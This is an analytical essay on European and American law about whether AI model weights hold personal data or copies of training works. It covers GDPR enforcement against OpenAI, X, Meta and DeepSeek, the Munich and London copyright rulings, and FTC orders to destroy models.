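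| Case | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italian authority and OpenAI, 2023 | Provisional concerns about legal basis, information, accuracy and children | Temporary restriction, then nine conditions |
| Italian authority and OpenAI, 2024 | Several breaches, including no proof of a legal basis identified before training | €15 million fine and a publicity campaign, both annulled in 2026 |
| Irish authority and X, 2024 | No final finding | X agreed to stop using EU users' posts to train Grok |
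| Cologne court and Meta, 2025 | Training lawful on a preliminary examination | Application to stop it refused |
| Schleswig court and Meta, 2025 | Application not urgent | Application to stop it refused |
| Italian authority and DeepSeek, 2025 | Failure to engage with GDPR requirements | Restriction on processing Italian users' data |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), acted first. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), names, email addresses and parts of payment card details may also have been visible. The Garante opened an investigation that went well beyond the bug, and ten days after the incident it temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy.

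In April the Garante suspended the restriction on the condition that OpenAI meet nine requirements, set out in the *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Most were about informing the public, giving people ways to object and checking users' ages. One required OpenAI to change its legal basis for training on users' data from its contract with them to either consent or legitimate interests. The Garante did not require OpenAI to retrain GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

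The third condition came closest to requiring a change to the model's weights. OpenAI had to let people in Italy have their personal data corrected if ChatGPT used it inaccurately when generating text, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. The condition did not specify where the data had to be deleted from, so it left open whether a filter would be enough. OpenAI replied that it had created a form for objections and erasure requests and was still researching correction. ChatGPT returned to Italy without a public decision on whether OpenAI had to remove false information about someone from the model.

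In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had not proved that it identified a legal basis for training before training began. This breach does not depend on what the weights contain, because OpenAI would have committed it even if it had deleted the models the next day.

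The court in Rome that heard OpenAI's appeal annulled both penalties on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It upheld the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", when a company has its main or only EU establishment in one country, that country's authority leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision.

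The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches OpenAI had completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland its files on continuing breaches. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a case moves to the new lead authority if no final decision has been adopted. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the judgment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully, a question that now falls in principle to Ireland. The Garante has temporarily removed the annulled decision from its website.

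The Rome court described the 2019 opinion as soft law rather than a primary source of EU law, but followed it as an authoritative guide. A court reviewing an order to erase a model might well do the same with Opinion 28/2024, which the EDPB adopted under the same article of the GDPR.

### Ireland and X

In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to suspend the processing permanently, and the case ended in September, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Stopping the processing does not change a model already trained on the posts, and the paper reports no commitment by X to retrain or delete any such model.

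The Data Protection Commission (2025) later opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully processed the posts to train the Grok models. If the Commission finds the training unlawful, it will have to decide whether deleting posts from a dataset is a sufficient remedy, which is the choice described in paragraph 114.

The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a second inquiry on 17 February 2026 into sexualised images of people, including children, that Grok appears to have generated without their consent. The inquiry focuses on what Grok produced and X published, which an authority can assess without establishing whether the model had memorised anyone's photograph.

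### Meta and the German courts

In June 2024, after discussions with the DPC, Meta paused its plan to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The DPC did not prohibit the training, and Meta resumed its plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object, measures to remove identifying details from the training data, and output filters.

A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' data. The Hamburg data protection commissioner reportedly also began urgent proceedings to keep German users' data out of the training for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). The court refused the consumer organisation's application on 23 May, and Meta started training on 27 May as planned.

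The Cologne court held, on a preliminary examination, that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. It said that AI systems normally consisted only of parameters for calculating probabilities and were not comparable to a data archive. But it accepted that a model might memorise personal data and output it, and treated this risk as legally relevant. It could therefore weigh the risk of memorisation without deciding whether Meta's model contained anyone's data.

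The court also recognised that Meta could delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent, which called into question a central right of the people concerned. Meta replied that it would not use such data in future training, so the information would in effect fade. The consumer organisation did not challenge this in detail, and the court accepted that it reduced the danger of irreversible harm. Researchers would have to measure how quickly memorised data fades, if it fades at all. If Meta published the weights, any memorised data would remain in the copies people had already downloaded.

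D64 (2025), a German civil society association, cites the case as evidence that developers systematically neglect safeguards against memorisation. It was responding to a consultation by Germany's federal data protection commissioner, who asked which safeguards developers use, such as removing duplicates or training on anonymised data. The case shows that Meta relied on removing identifying details, but it includes no measurement of how much Meta's models memorise.

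Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing sensitive data, such as data about a person's health, religion or sexual orientation. The court accepted that the training set would include such data, some of it posted by people other than those it concerned. But it held that, where a developer does not target sensitive data, the prohibition applies only after the person concerned asks for its removal. The court took this idea from a CJEU judgment on search engines.

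In a case brought by a Dutch foundation, the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) pointed out a weakness in that comparison. People can look themselves up in a search engine, but not all of them can find out whether a company has used their data to train a model. Brandvold can't realistically ask Meta to remove a neighbour's post about her if she doesn't know that Meta used it for training.

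The Schleswig court rejected the foundation's application on 12 August 2025 as too late, because Meta had announced its plans in mid-April and the foundation did not apply until the end of June. In passing, the judges went further than the Cologne court on the weights. Meta had conceded that its model might output personal data about private individuals, although it called the probability extremely low. The judges considered it certain that a model contains any data it can output despite measures to prevent this. They also thought that Meta was very probably breaching Article 9 in both the dataset and the model, and noted that the Hamburg Commissioner had raised the issue at the hearing.

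The judges' statement contradicts the Hamburg position of 2024, but they had little technical evidence for their view, and a model can also output personal data by guessing. The statement did not affect the outcome, so it has limited weight as a precedent.

### DeepSeek and complaints about false statements

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 (Chiara, 2025). In its review of 2025, the authority describes the measure as a restriction on two Chinese companies' processing of Italian users' data (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2026). Cross-Border Data Forum reported in March 2026 that the ban was still in place and DeepSeek was effectively shut out of the Italian market.

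DeepSeek also publishes models as open weights, and the Garante's restriction on how its service handles users' data does not affect copies that people already run on their own computers. If those weights hold personal data, the Garante would have to act against each company or public body that uses them.

Complaints about false statements concern the weights more directly, because the person wants the model to stop associating them with something untrue. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to the Polish authority about invented biographical details in ChatGPT's answers. In April 2024 noyb, the campaign group founded by Max Schrems, filed a complaint in Austria because ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking all information about that person.

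In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. Fine-tuning would change the model's weights, but the authority could uphold the complaint without deciding what the weights contain, because the false statement is itself personal data. It could order OpenAI to prevent the statement from appearing again and leave the method to the company.

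### Why the weights have stayed out of the orders

In practice, authorities have controlled which data goes into training, what companies tell the public and who can use a service. These measures work quickly. Within weeks of Italy's restriction in 2023, OpenAI published a new privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks. An order to erase a model would take longer to prepare, and the developer would almost certainly challenge it in court.

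Jurisdiction has slowed enforcement too. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also investigated ChatGPT's launch, but by March 2026 none had published a final decision, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The Rome court noted that other authorities had passed their files to Ireland.

Authorities could decide most of these cases without determining what the weights contain, since a company that scrapes data without a legal basis breaks the law before training begins. The EDPB, the French CNIL and the British ICO also say, in general terms, that a model can contain personal data. This record alone therefore doesn't prove that authorities are avoiding the question, but in these cases none has applied that view to a named product and ordered its developer to remove the data from the weights.

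The evidence that authorities avoided deciding whether models contain their training data is stronger where the answer would have affected the remedy. The Garante required inaccurate data to be deleted if it could not be corrected, but let ChatGPT return without specifying whether this meant deletion from the model. The Cologne court acknowledged that deletion from a model was difficult, then relied on Meta's assurance that the information would fade. Both cases were urgent and left little time for technical tests, which is a reasonable explanation for leaving the question open. The authorities in the United States and South Korea that have ordered companies to delete models did so under different laws.

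An authority would find it harder to decide a direct request for erasure from the weights without considering whether the model contains personal data. If Brandvold asked for this and the developer refused because its model was anonymous, the authority would have to assess that claim. Even then, it might find only that the developer's documents did not prove anonymity, without establishing whether the model held anything about her.

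The lack of final decisions also weakens the check that the EDPB expects from businesses using someone else's model. As long as rulings on unlawful training are rare, a business such as a recruitment agency will usually find none against the model it uses, whether or not the training was lawful.

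## Copyright courts on whether a model holds copies of works

Data protection authorities could usually act on how a company collected its training data without deciding what the weights contain. Copyright owners have more reason to seek a ruling on that, because a claim that training infringed copyright often fails. The developer may have trained the model in another country, or an exception may allow the training. If the finished model is a copy of the work, the owner can sue wherever someone stores or offers the model.

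Courts in Germany and England have ruled on claims that AI models hold copies of works. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA won against OpenAI in November 2025 and against Suno, an American music generator, in July 2026. In London, the picture agency Getty Images lost to Stability AI in November 2025.

### Lyrics from ChatGPT

GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The case concerned only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained them on the lyrics, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

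GEMA's evidence was a set of chats in which someone asked ChatGPT for a song's lyrics. The prompts named the song but did not contain its lyrics, and ChatGPT supplied at least a large part of them. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training data and only reflect what they have learned from the dataset as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for the outputs because they write the prompts.

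The court rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025. It compared the lyrics with the outputs, found the matches too long and distinctive to be chance, and concluded that the models had memorised the songs. It held that this memorisation was a reproduction in the weights, and that OpenAI had made further reproductions in the outputs. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, give GEMA information about its use of them, and pay damages.

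The court inferred what the model's weights contained from its outputs. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticises the court for giving decisive weight to prompts that only looked simple, and for treating selected screenshots as proof that the songs were stored. The selection matters much less for whether the model holds the lyrics than for how often an ordinary user would get them, since even one long verse that was not in the prompt must have come from the model. But a few screenshots about nine very popular songs are poor evidence about other works in the training data.

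OpenAI's appeal was pending when MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* discussed the judgment, and its authority is limited until a higher court has ruled.

### Melodies from Suno

"Atemlos durch die Nacht" was also one of the six songs in GEMA's case against Suno (42 O 763/25). This time GEMA relied on the music. The others were "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". The same chamber of the Munich Regional Court I (2026) that had decided the OpenAI case decided this one on 31 July, so the two rulings do not independently confirm each other.

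Suno had trained its model in the United States on millions of complete recordings, including these songs, which it had copied from YouTube. It cut the audio into pieces of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and turned them into tokens that record properties such as volume and timbre but not finer detail. The finished product combines a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots, with a diffusion model, which learns to produce sound by removing noise from a signal.

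GEMA's staff and lawyers typed a song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" into Suno, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. The judges played the originals and Suno's versions in court and found the originals clearly recognisable in Suno's versions.

Because GEMA had supplied the words, the parties disputed whether the words could have produced the tune. Suno argued that syllable count and stresses dictate the rhythm and the shape of the melody. The court accepted that lyrics affect phrasing, but not that they determine pitch, intervals, harmony or tempo. The same words can become a slow ballad or a fast dance track, so the melody had to come from the model.

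Suno also complained that GEMA had provoked the results with thousands of prompts. The court counted 3,779, of which only 338 concerned the six songs: 176 for "Atemlos", 124 for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 for each of the others. For each song, GEMA submitted the output that it thought showed the infringement most clearly. In the court's view, repeating an identical prompt does not steer the model, because the input, the weights and the resulting probabilities are the same each time.

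That is right about steering, but repetition also gives a claimant more outputs to choose from. Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, so 176 prompts can yield 352 recordings, and 4 prompts can yield 8. Suppose a model that had never learned a song had a one in 1,000 chance of producing something very similar each time:

1 − 0.999³⁵² ≈ 0.30, or 30%

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%

This objection therefore hardly applies to the evidence for "Mambo No. 5". It would be a serious objection to the evidence for "Atemlos" if accidental close matches were as common as one in 1,000, but the chance of composing most of a known melody by accident is surely far smaller. GEMA said that its other prompts had also produced infringing music. A count of how many did would have answered the objection directly.

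Suno asked the court to appoint an expert to determine whether the songs were stored in the model. The court refused. It considered the legal status of material spread across weights a question for judges, found that Suno's own expert report lacked supporting facts, and noted that Suno had offered no other plausible explanation for the outputs. It relied instead on published research, including Cooper and Grimmelmann's paper and a 2025 study of music models by Roh and colleagues, who gave Suno's model nonsense lyrics that sounded like the real ones and got music very close to the original.

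Whether a song is in the weights is partly a question of fact, though, and an expert could have helped answer it. The obvious test is to enter the lyrics of songs released after training and see how often Suno comes as close to their real tunes as it did to the songs in this case. The judges didn't need this test because the songs were long and recognisable, but a court would need it for a four-bar phrase or a stock chord progression.

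### The comparison with compressed files

German courts define a reproduction as a physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The Munich judges therefore had to find that the songs were fixed in the model and that people could perceive them with some technical aid.

The Munich judges compared the model to an MP3 file when they considered fixation. MP3 compression permanently discards parts of the sound, chiefly those that listeners would not notice, so the file is much smaller than the recording and differs from it. The CJEU still treats storing a song as an MP3 as reproduction. The judges also cited a comparison with progressive JPEG images, in which information about any one part of the picture is scattered through the file. A model can likewise contain a song even if no single weight contains a recognisable part of it.

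Suno argued that model weights differ from an MP3 because there is no "parameter player" that reads songs out of them. The court answered that Suno's music generator does this on an ordinary computer. It added that a copy may exist even if extracting the work takes special knowledge or full access to the weights. German commentators disagree about this last point.

Suno's remaining argument was that an alleged copy must be precisely and objectively identifiable. It took this requirement from a case in which the CJEU refused copyright protection for the taste of a spreadable cheese because a taste cannot be identified that way. The Munich court held that the requirement only governs what can be a work, and a song meets it whatever form the copy takes.

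The comparison with MP3 has limits. An MP3 player contains nothing of the song, and the file gives the same result every time. A model is both the file and the player, it holds traces of millions of works at once, and its output varies. A better way to apply the comparison is to ask how much information someone still has to add to get the work back. Take a passage of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Without any help, specifying it takes about 15 bits per token, or 1,500 bits. With the model's predictions, each token takes −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct one:

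p = 0.99: 100 × 0.0145 ≈ 1.5 bits

p = 0.10: 100 × 3.32 ≈ 332 bits

In the first case the model and the prompt together supply almost the whole passage, while in the second someone must add 332 bits. If a similar model not trained on the passage would need 350 bits, training on it saved only 18, and the rest of the help came from general knowledge of the language. The comparison must also account for what the prompt supplies. GEMA's prompts supplied all the words of "Forever Young" and none of its melody, so only the melody was evidence of what Suno's model held.

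On this approach, the comparison with compression fits a heavily memorised work well but the rest of the training data badly. It also weakens two common objections. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the IPKat blog, points out that memorised material is distributed across a network, and that a model has room for only a tiny fraction of its training data. Distribution does not rule out a copy if a JPEG, whose data is also scattered, counts as one. Suno also argued from capacity, saying its weights had no room for even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA was suing over six songs and did not have to explain why the model had memorised those.

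A harder problem is that a model's output varies. In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń describes memorisation as a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive, and asks whether it should count as reproduction. The Munich court reasoned that randomness enters only after the network has computed its probabilities, and that the law does not require a copy to be repeatable.

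This reasoning holds for songs that Suno produced within a few attempts. But the model also computes a fixed probability for a passage it would produce once in a billion billion attempts, and the court set no minimum probability. Its reasoning gives no reason to treat such a passage differently, except that a claimant could hardly prove from outputs that the model contains a copy.

### The exception for text and data mining

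The reproduction could still have been lawful, because EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns and other information. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose, unless the owner has reserved the right. It does not entitle authors to payment for these copies.

The Munich court distinguished three phases: collecting works and converting them into training data, training the model, and using it. The text and data mining exception covers copies made in the first phase, since developers need them for the analysis. The analysis itself requires no permission if it extracts only information, such as which chords tend to follow each other. But the court held that the exception did not cover the songs that remained in Suno's weights after training, because those copies served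 no further analysis.

Suno argued that the exception covers every copy that arises in connection with the analysis. It also relied on the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It claimed that developers who meet these requirements need no licences. The court found that the requirements exist to help copyright owners enforce their rights, and do not replace those rights.

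Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* concludes from the earlier judgment that the exception permits training as long as the training does not lead to memorisation, and this conclusion fits the present judgment too. It gives developers a reason to remove duplicates and test their models. It also makes their legal position uncertain, because nobody knows exactly which works a model will memorise until training ends. A developer may copy a song lawfully and later find that the resulting model infringes copyright in it. The court accepted this consequence, reasoning that the risk of memorisation comes entirely from the developer and that a wider exception would leave authors to bear it without payment.

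### What Suno has to stop doing

The order prohibits Suno from reproducing the six works in Germany "by storing parameters or other data structures" in a model, as it did in versions 3.5 and 4. For each breach, the court can fine Suno up to €250,000 or, if Suno does not pay, order up to six months' detention. The order also prohibits Suno from communicating the works to the public in Germany by offering such a model, and from reproducing the altered versions that GEMA had submitted. Suno must disclose its use of some of the songs and the income from that use, and must pay damages.

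The court also barred Suno from copying the songs in the United States to train a music model, ruling on a claim GEMA brought under American law. Suno had argued that the copying was fair use and that a German court had no jurisdiction over training there.

The order specifies a result and leaves the method to Suno, so it does not require retraining. GEMA did not ask for the model to be destroyed, though copyright law can provide for the destruction of unlawful copies. Suno had introduced filters against copyrighted lyrics, but filters cannot end a reproduction that consists of storing the weights. Suno could remove the songs from the model, if it finds a way that works, or move the model out of Germany.

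The storage ban depends heavily on where the servers are. Conventus Law reports that the court found an outside provider kept the model on servers in Germany to give German users faster responses, and that it disregarded Suno's denial because it came too late. If Suno moved the model to servers in Ohio, it would no longer store the songs in Germany but would still offer the model to German users, so the ban on communicating the works to the public matters more in practice.

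GEMA can enforce most of the order before the judgment is final if it provides security, which is €150,000 for each of the main prohibitions. The judgment, like the one against OpenAI, is from a court of first instance.

### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

The London case was originally much wider. Getty claimed that Stability AI had used millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. During the trial, Getty dropped its copyright claim over training because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them.

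That left secondary infringement, which covers businesses that import, possess or distribute an "infringing copy" that may have been made abroad. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion there would have infringed copyright because training involves copying the photographs. This argument did not require the weights to contain any photographs, and Getty did not claim that they did. According to the technical evidence, the model learns statistical patterns from its training images without storing them.

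Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights can qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, so it must have contained the work at some point. In an earlier English case, a memory chip in a games console had been an infringing copy of a game while it briefly held the game's data. Training had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but on the evidence before her they had never held Getty's photographs.

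The judge made no order against the model on copyright grounds. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over images that carried versions of its watermark.

### How far the courts disagree

Commentators often present the Munich and London rulings as opposites. The courts were answering different questions on different evidence.

| | Munich (OpenAI and Suno) | London (Stability AI) |
|---|---|---|
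| Legal question | Does the model reproduce the songs? | Is the model an "infringing copy" made abroad? |
| Outputs supporting the claim | Recognisable lyrics and melodies | None, after Getty dropped its output claim |
| Storage in the weights | Disputed, and inferred from the outputs | Not alleged |
| Type of model | Language model; transformer with diffusion model | Diffusion model for images |

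The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because both are compatible with a rule that a model is a copy only of the works it has memorised. The Munich court did not hold that training on a song makes the model a copy of it, and GEMA would have lost without outputs in which the songs were recognisable. Mrs Justice Smith did not have to decide whether a model that can recite a work contains a copy of it.

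The type of model does not fully explain why the rulings differ. Suno's product includes a diffusion model, and image generators can also memorise works. In 2023, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini extracted about a hundred near-copies of training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion, focusing on images that appeared many times in the training data. The finding that Stable Diffusion stores no works is therefore limited to Getty's photographs and the evidence in that trial. A photographer whose picture was extracted could bring a different case.

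The courts still disagree somewhat about what storage means. The English judge treated weights shaped by a work as different in kind from a medium that holds the work, while the Munich court regards weights as such a medium if the work has shaped them strongly enough. If a claimant in London proved that a model can output a whole novel, the defendant would argue that the weights still contain only learned patterns, and the Getty judgment would give that argument some support.

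Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to hold Stability liable for copyright infringement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If the court accepts Getty's interpretation from trial, English law will be stricter than the Munich rulings. A model trained abroad by copying that would have been unlawful in the United Kingdom could then be an infringing copy even if it had memorised nothing. If the court dismisses the appeal, it will remain an open question whether a model that has memorised works is an infringing copy, and a claimant who can show memorisation could still argue that it is.

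### The case before the EU's highest court

The Munich judgments interpret a right that EU law defines, so the CJEU has final authority over their central point. The CJEU is considering a case about generative AI, *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), but may well decide it without addressing weights.

Like Company runs Hungarian news websites. It complained that Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, had given users the content of its articles, including one about a plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and that Google had trained its models on its articles. A court in Budapest asked the CJEU whether such training and answers infringe press publishers' rights. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* explains that the chatbot had almost certainly read the dolphin article live on the website, because the article was too recent to have been in the training data. The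 chatbot's answer is therefore not evidence of what its model had memorised.

The CJEU heard the parties on 10 March 2026. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who gives the judges an independent, non-binding opinion, asked some of the questions. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, Guadamuz (2026), who opposes treating a model's weights as copies, called one line of Szpunar's questioning "particularly problematic".

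Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the CJEU on 3 November to declare the two questions about training inadmissible. Nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and the publishers' right covers the "online use" of press publications, which does not include training. On the remaining questions, he concluded that a chatbot can infringe that right in some circumstances when it retrieves articles and reuses them in its answers (summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

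He still discusses training at length, to assist the judges. In his view, using works to train a language model involves acts of reproduction, and he considers "the trained model in itself" separately from the training process. But he describes some of his views on these hypothetical matters as provisional and reserves the right to refine them in later cases. The opinion therefore does not establish that weights are copies.

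The case was under deliberation after the opinion, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, has urged the CJEU to be cautious with it. The court has good reason to be cautious about weights in particular, because it would be ruling on memorisation in a case with no evidence of it. GEMA's dispute with OpenAI would suit the question much better, and a German appeal court could refer it to the CJEU.

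### The American cases

American courts have decided far more AI copyright cases, but none has ruled on whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised. Some claimants argued more broadly that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. A derivative work is an adaptation, such as a film based on a novel. Judges rejected this theory in *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria called it "nonsensical" because nobody could understand Meta's Llama models as an adaptation of the claimants' books. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, another court dismissed a similar claim that every output of a model trained on a book infringes that book's copyright.

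These rulings defeat claims that rely on training alone, but they do not address cases where an owner can show that a particular model retains a particular work. In August 2024 the judge in *Andersen* let the artists proceed with an amended claim that Stable Diffusion contains their works, without deciding whether the claim was true. He did not think the claim had to fail at that stage because the works might be in the model only as mathematical representations.

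The two fair use rulings of June 2025 did not decide whether a model holds copies of works. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge assumed, for the sake of argument, that the models retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books, and still found the training lawful. The plaintiffs had not alleged that any infringing copies reached users. In *Kadrey*, the evidence was that Llama would produce no more than about 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books. This does not contradict the finding that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter*, because J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff.

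*Bartz* also shows that ruling a model to be a copy would not end an American case, since the developer could still argue that the copy in the weights is fair use. In Munich, OpenAI and Suno had only the much narrower exception for text and data mining. The September 2026 appeal ruling against the legal research company ROSS does not help decide whether a model is a copy or whether such a copy is fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed it was not deciding a case about generative AI.

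### Three American answers

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it under the American copyright statute, because someone can reconstruct the work from the model. They reject the defence that a model is a neutral tool like a video recorder, which contains no films until its owner records one. In their view, the developer's choices in training leave some works already inside the model and make it better at producing those works than others.

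This view has the advantage of tying the legal answer to something researchers can measure. Its weakness is that its definition of reconstruction includes recovery "by any means", so a passage that only an expert with the weights and a great deal of computing power can recover counts the same as one that appears on request. Everyone who downloads the weights would then copy every such passage, usually with no way of knowing it is there. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* also disputes that a model contains a copy of a work just because the work can be reconstructed from it.

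The US Copyright Office took a position close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's in the pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training, released in May 2025. The Office thinks a model's weights can infringe the right of reproduction if they have retained a substantial amount of a work's protected expression. It reasons that if a model produces such expression and the prompt did not contain it, the expression must be in the weights in some form. Copying those weights, such as by distributing the model, may then infringe copyright in the memorised works. The Munich court reasoned the same way about Suno's melodies.

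The Office leaves courts to decide how much expression is substantial and how reliably the model must produce it. It also assumes that the expression can come only from the prompt or from memory, but a model sometimes completes a predictable passage it has never seen. Courts may find the Office's analysis persuasive, but they are not bound by it.

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Mark Lemley and A. Feder Cooper predict that courts will take a functional approach, under which a model contains copies only of works that are straightforward to extract. They find little guidance in the statute or earlier cases, because copyright law has never had to classify stored information that might or might not produce a work. Cooper also co-wrote the paper with Grimmelmann. Lemley previously represented the defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, though he had no clients as of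 July 2026.

This test would spare developers liability for traces that no user will ever see, and judges could apply it without studying the weights. But anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 70B can get *Harry Potter* out of it, while customers of a chatbot that ran the same weights behind a good filter could not. The same file would be a copy on one computer and perhaps not on another, and a developer could change its legal status by improving the filter. Lemley and Cooper themselves call the likely result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changing the law.

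The Munich court would not accept the filter as a defense, because it counts a work as reproduced even if only someone with full access to the weights can perceive it. If anyone can extract a novel from an open-weight model, the model holds a copy under both the German test and the predicted American one, and the American developer would have to rely on fair use. If only a specialist can recover the novel, the same model file could be an unlawful copy in Munich but not count as a copy in California.

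## Ordering a model destroyed because of how it was made

An authority might want a model destroyed even if its weights hold no personal data, because the company built it by breaking the law and would otherwise keep the benefit. Lawyers call this remedy model disgorgement or algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement ordinarily means making a wrongdoer give up the profits of unlawful conduct, but here the developer gives up the model instead.

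To order a model destroyed because of how it was made, an authority has to show that the developer broke the law and that the model resulted from the breach. It doesn't need extraction tests or a finding that training data remains in the weights. The EDPB lists erasing the model as a possible measure against unlawful training, which could serve the same purpose, but the actual orders to destroy models come from the United States and South Korea.

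### Four orders by the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law, including a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Four of its cases since 2019 ended in orders that cover models or algorithms as well as data.

| Company and year | What it had to destroy besides the original data | Deadline | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|
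| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | "any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from the Facebook data | 10 days | Personality scoring |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Models or algorithms developed even partly with app users' biometric information | 90 days | Face recognition |
| WW International and Kurbo, 2022 | Models or algorithms developed even partly with children's personal information | 90 days | None described in the complaint |
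| Rite Aid, 2023 | "data, models, or algorithms" derived even partly from customers' images | 45 days | Face recognition |

The orders identify a model by the data used to make it, regardless of how many parameters it has. They also set no minimum for how much of that data must be unlawful.

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, wanted to predict American voters' personalities from their Facebook activity. For this project, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan ran a survey app that promised users it would not download their names or other identifying information. According to Commissioner Noah Phillips in *Opinion of the Commission* (2019), the app collected their Facebook IDs anyway. It gathered data on about 250,000 to 270,000 users and on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. Kogan trained an algorithm on the users' survey answers and the pages they had "liked", then used it to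 score the friends' personalities from their likes alone.

The simplest such algorithm is a list of numbers showing how strongly liking each page correlates with each personality trait. Those numbers might reveal nothing about any individual, so the algorithm could pass the EDPB's anonymity test. The FTC's *Final Order* covers it either way, and also bars Cambridge Analytica from "receiving any benefit" from the data. But the company was bankrupt and did not contest the case. Phillips cites the FTC's general power to write orders broad enough to prevent similar conduct, and gives no separate reason for including algorithms.

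Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges two deceptions. Everalbum said it used face recognition only if users turned it on, but until April 2019 it was on by default in most places and users there could not turn it off. The company also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. Neither charge concerns training, but between 2017 and 2019 Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to make four training sets.

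The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* combines erasure with disgorgement. Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It also had to delete "face embeddings", lists of numbers computed from someone's face, unless the user had consented to their creation. It had to destroy every model it had developed with users' biometric information, whether or not those users had consented.

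This matters because of the fourth training set. Everalbum discarded the models it built from the first two sets and submitted one built from the third to a US standards agency for accuracy tests. For the fourth, it used photos only from users who had turned face recognition on, and it sold the resulting technology to businesses under the name Paravision. The order's wording covers this model too. That seems to go further than taking away the gains of deception, since these users had agreed to face recognition, although the pop-up asked only whether they wanted Ever to create albums of them and their friends, not whether they would help train a security product. The FTC (2021) made the order final in May of that year.

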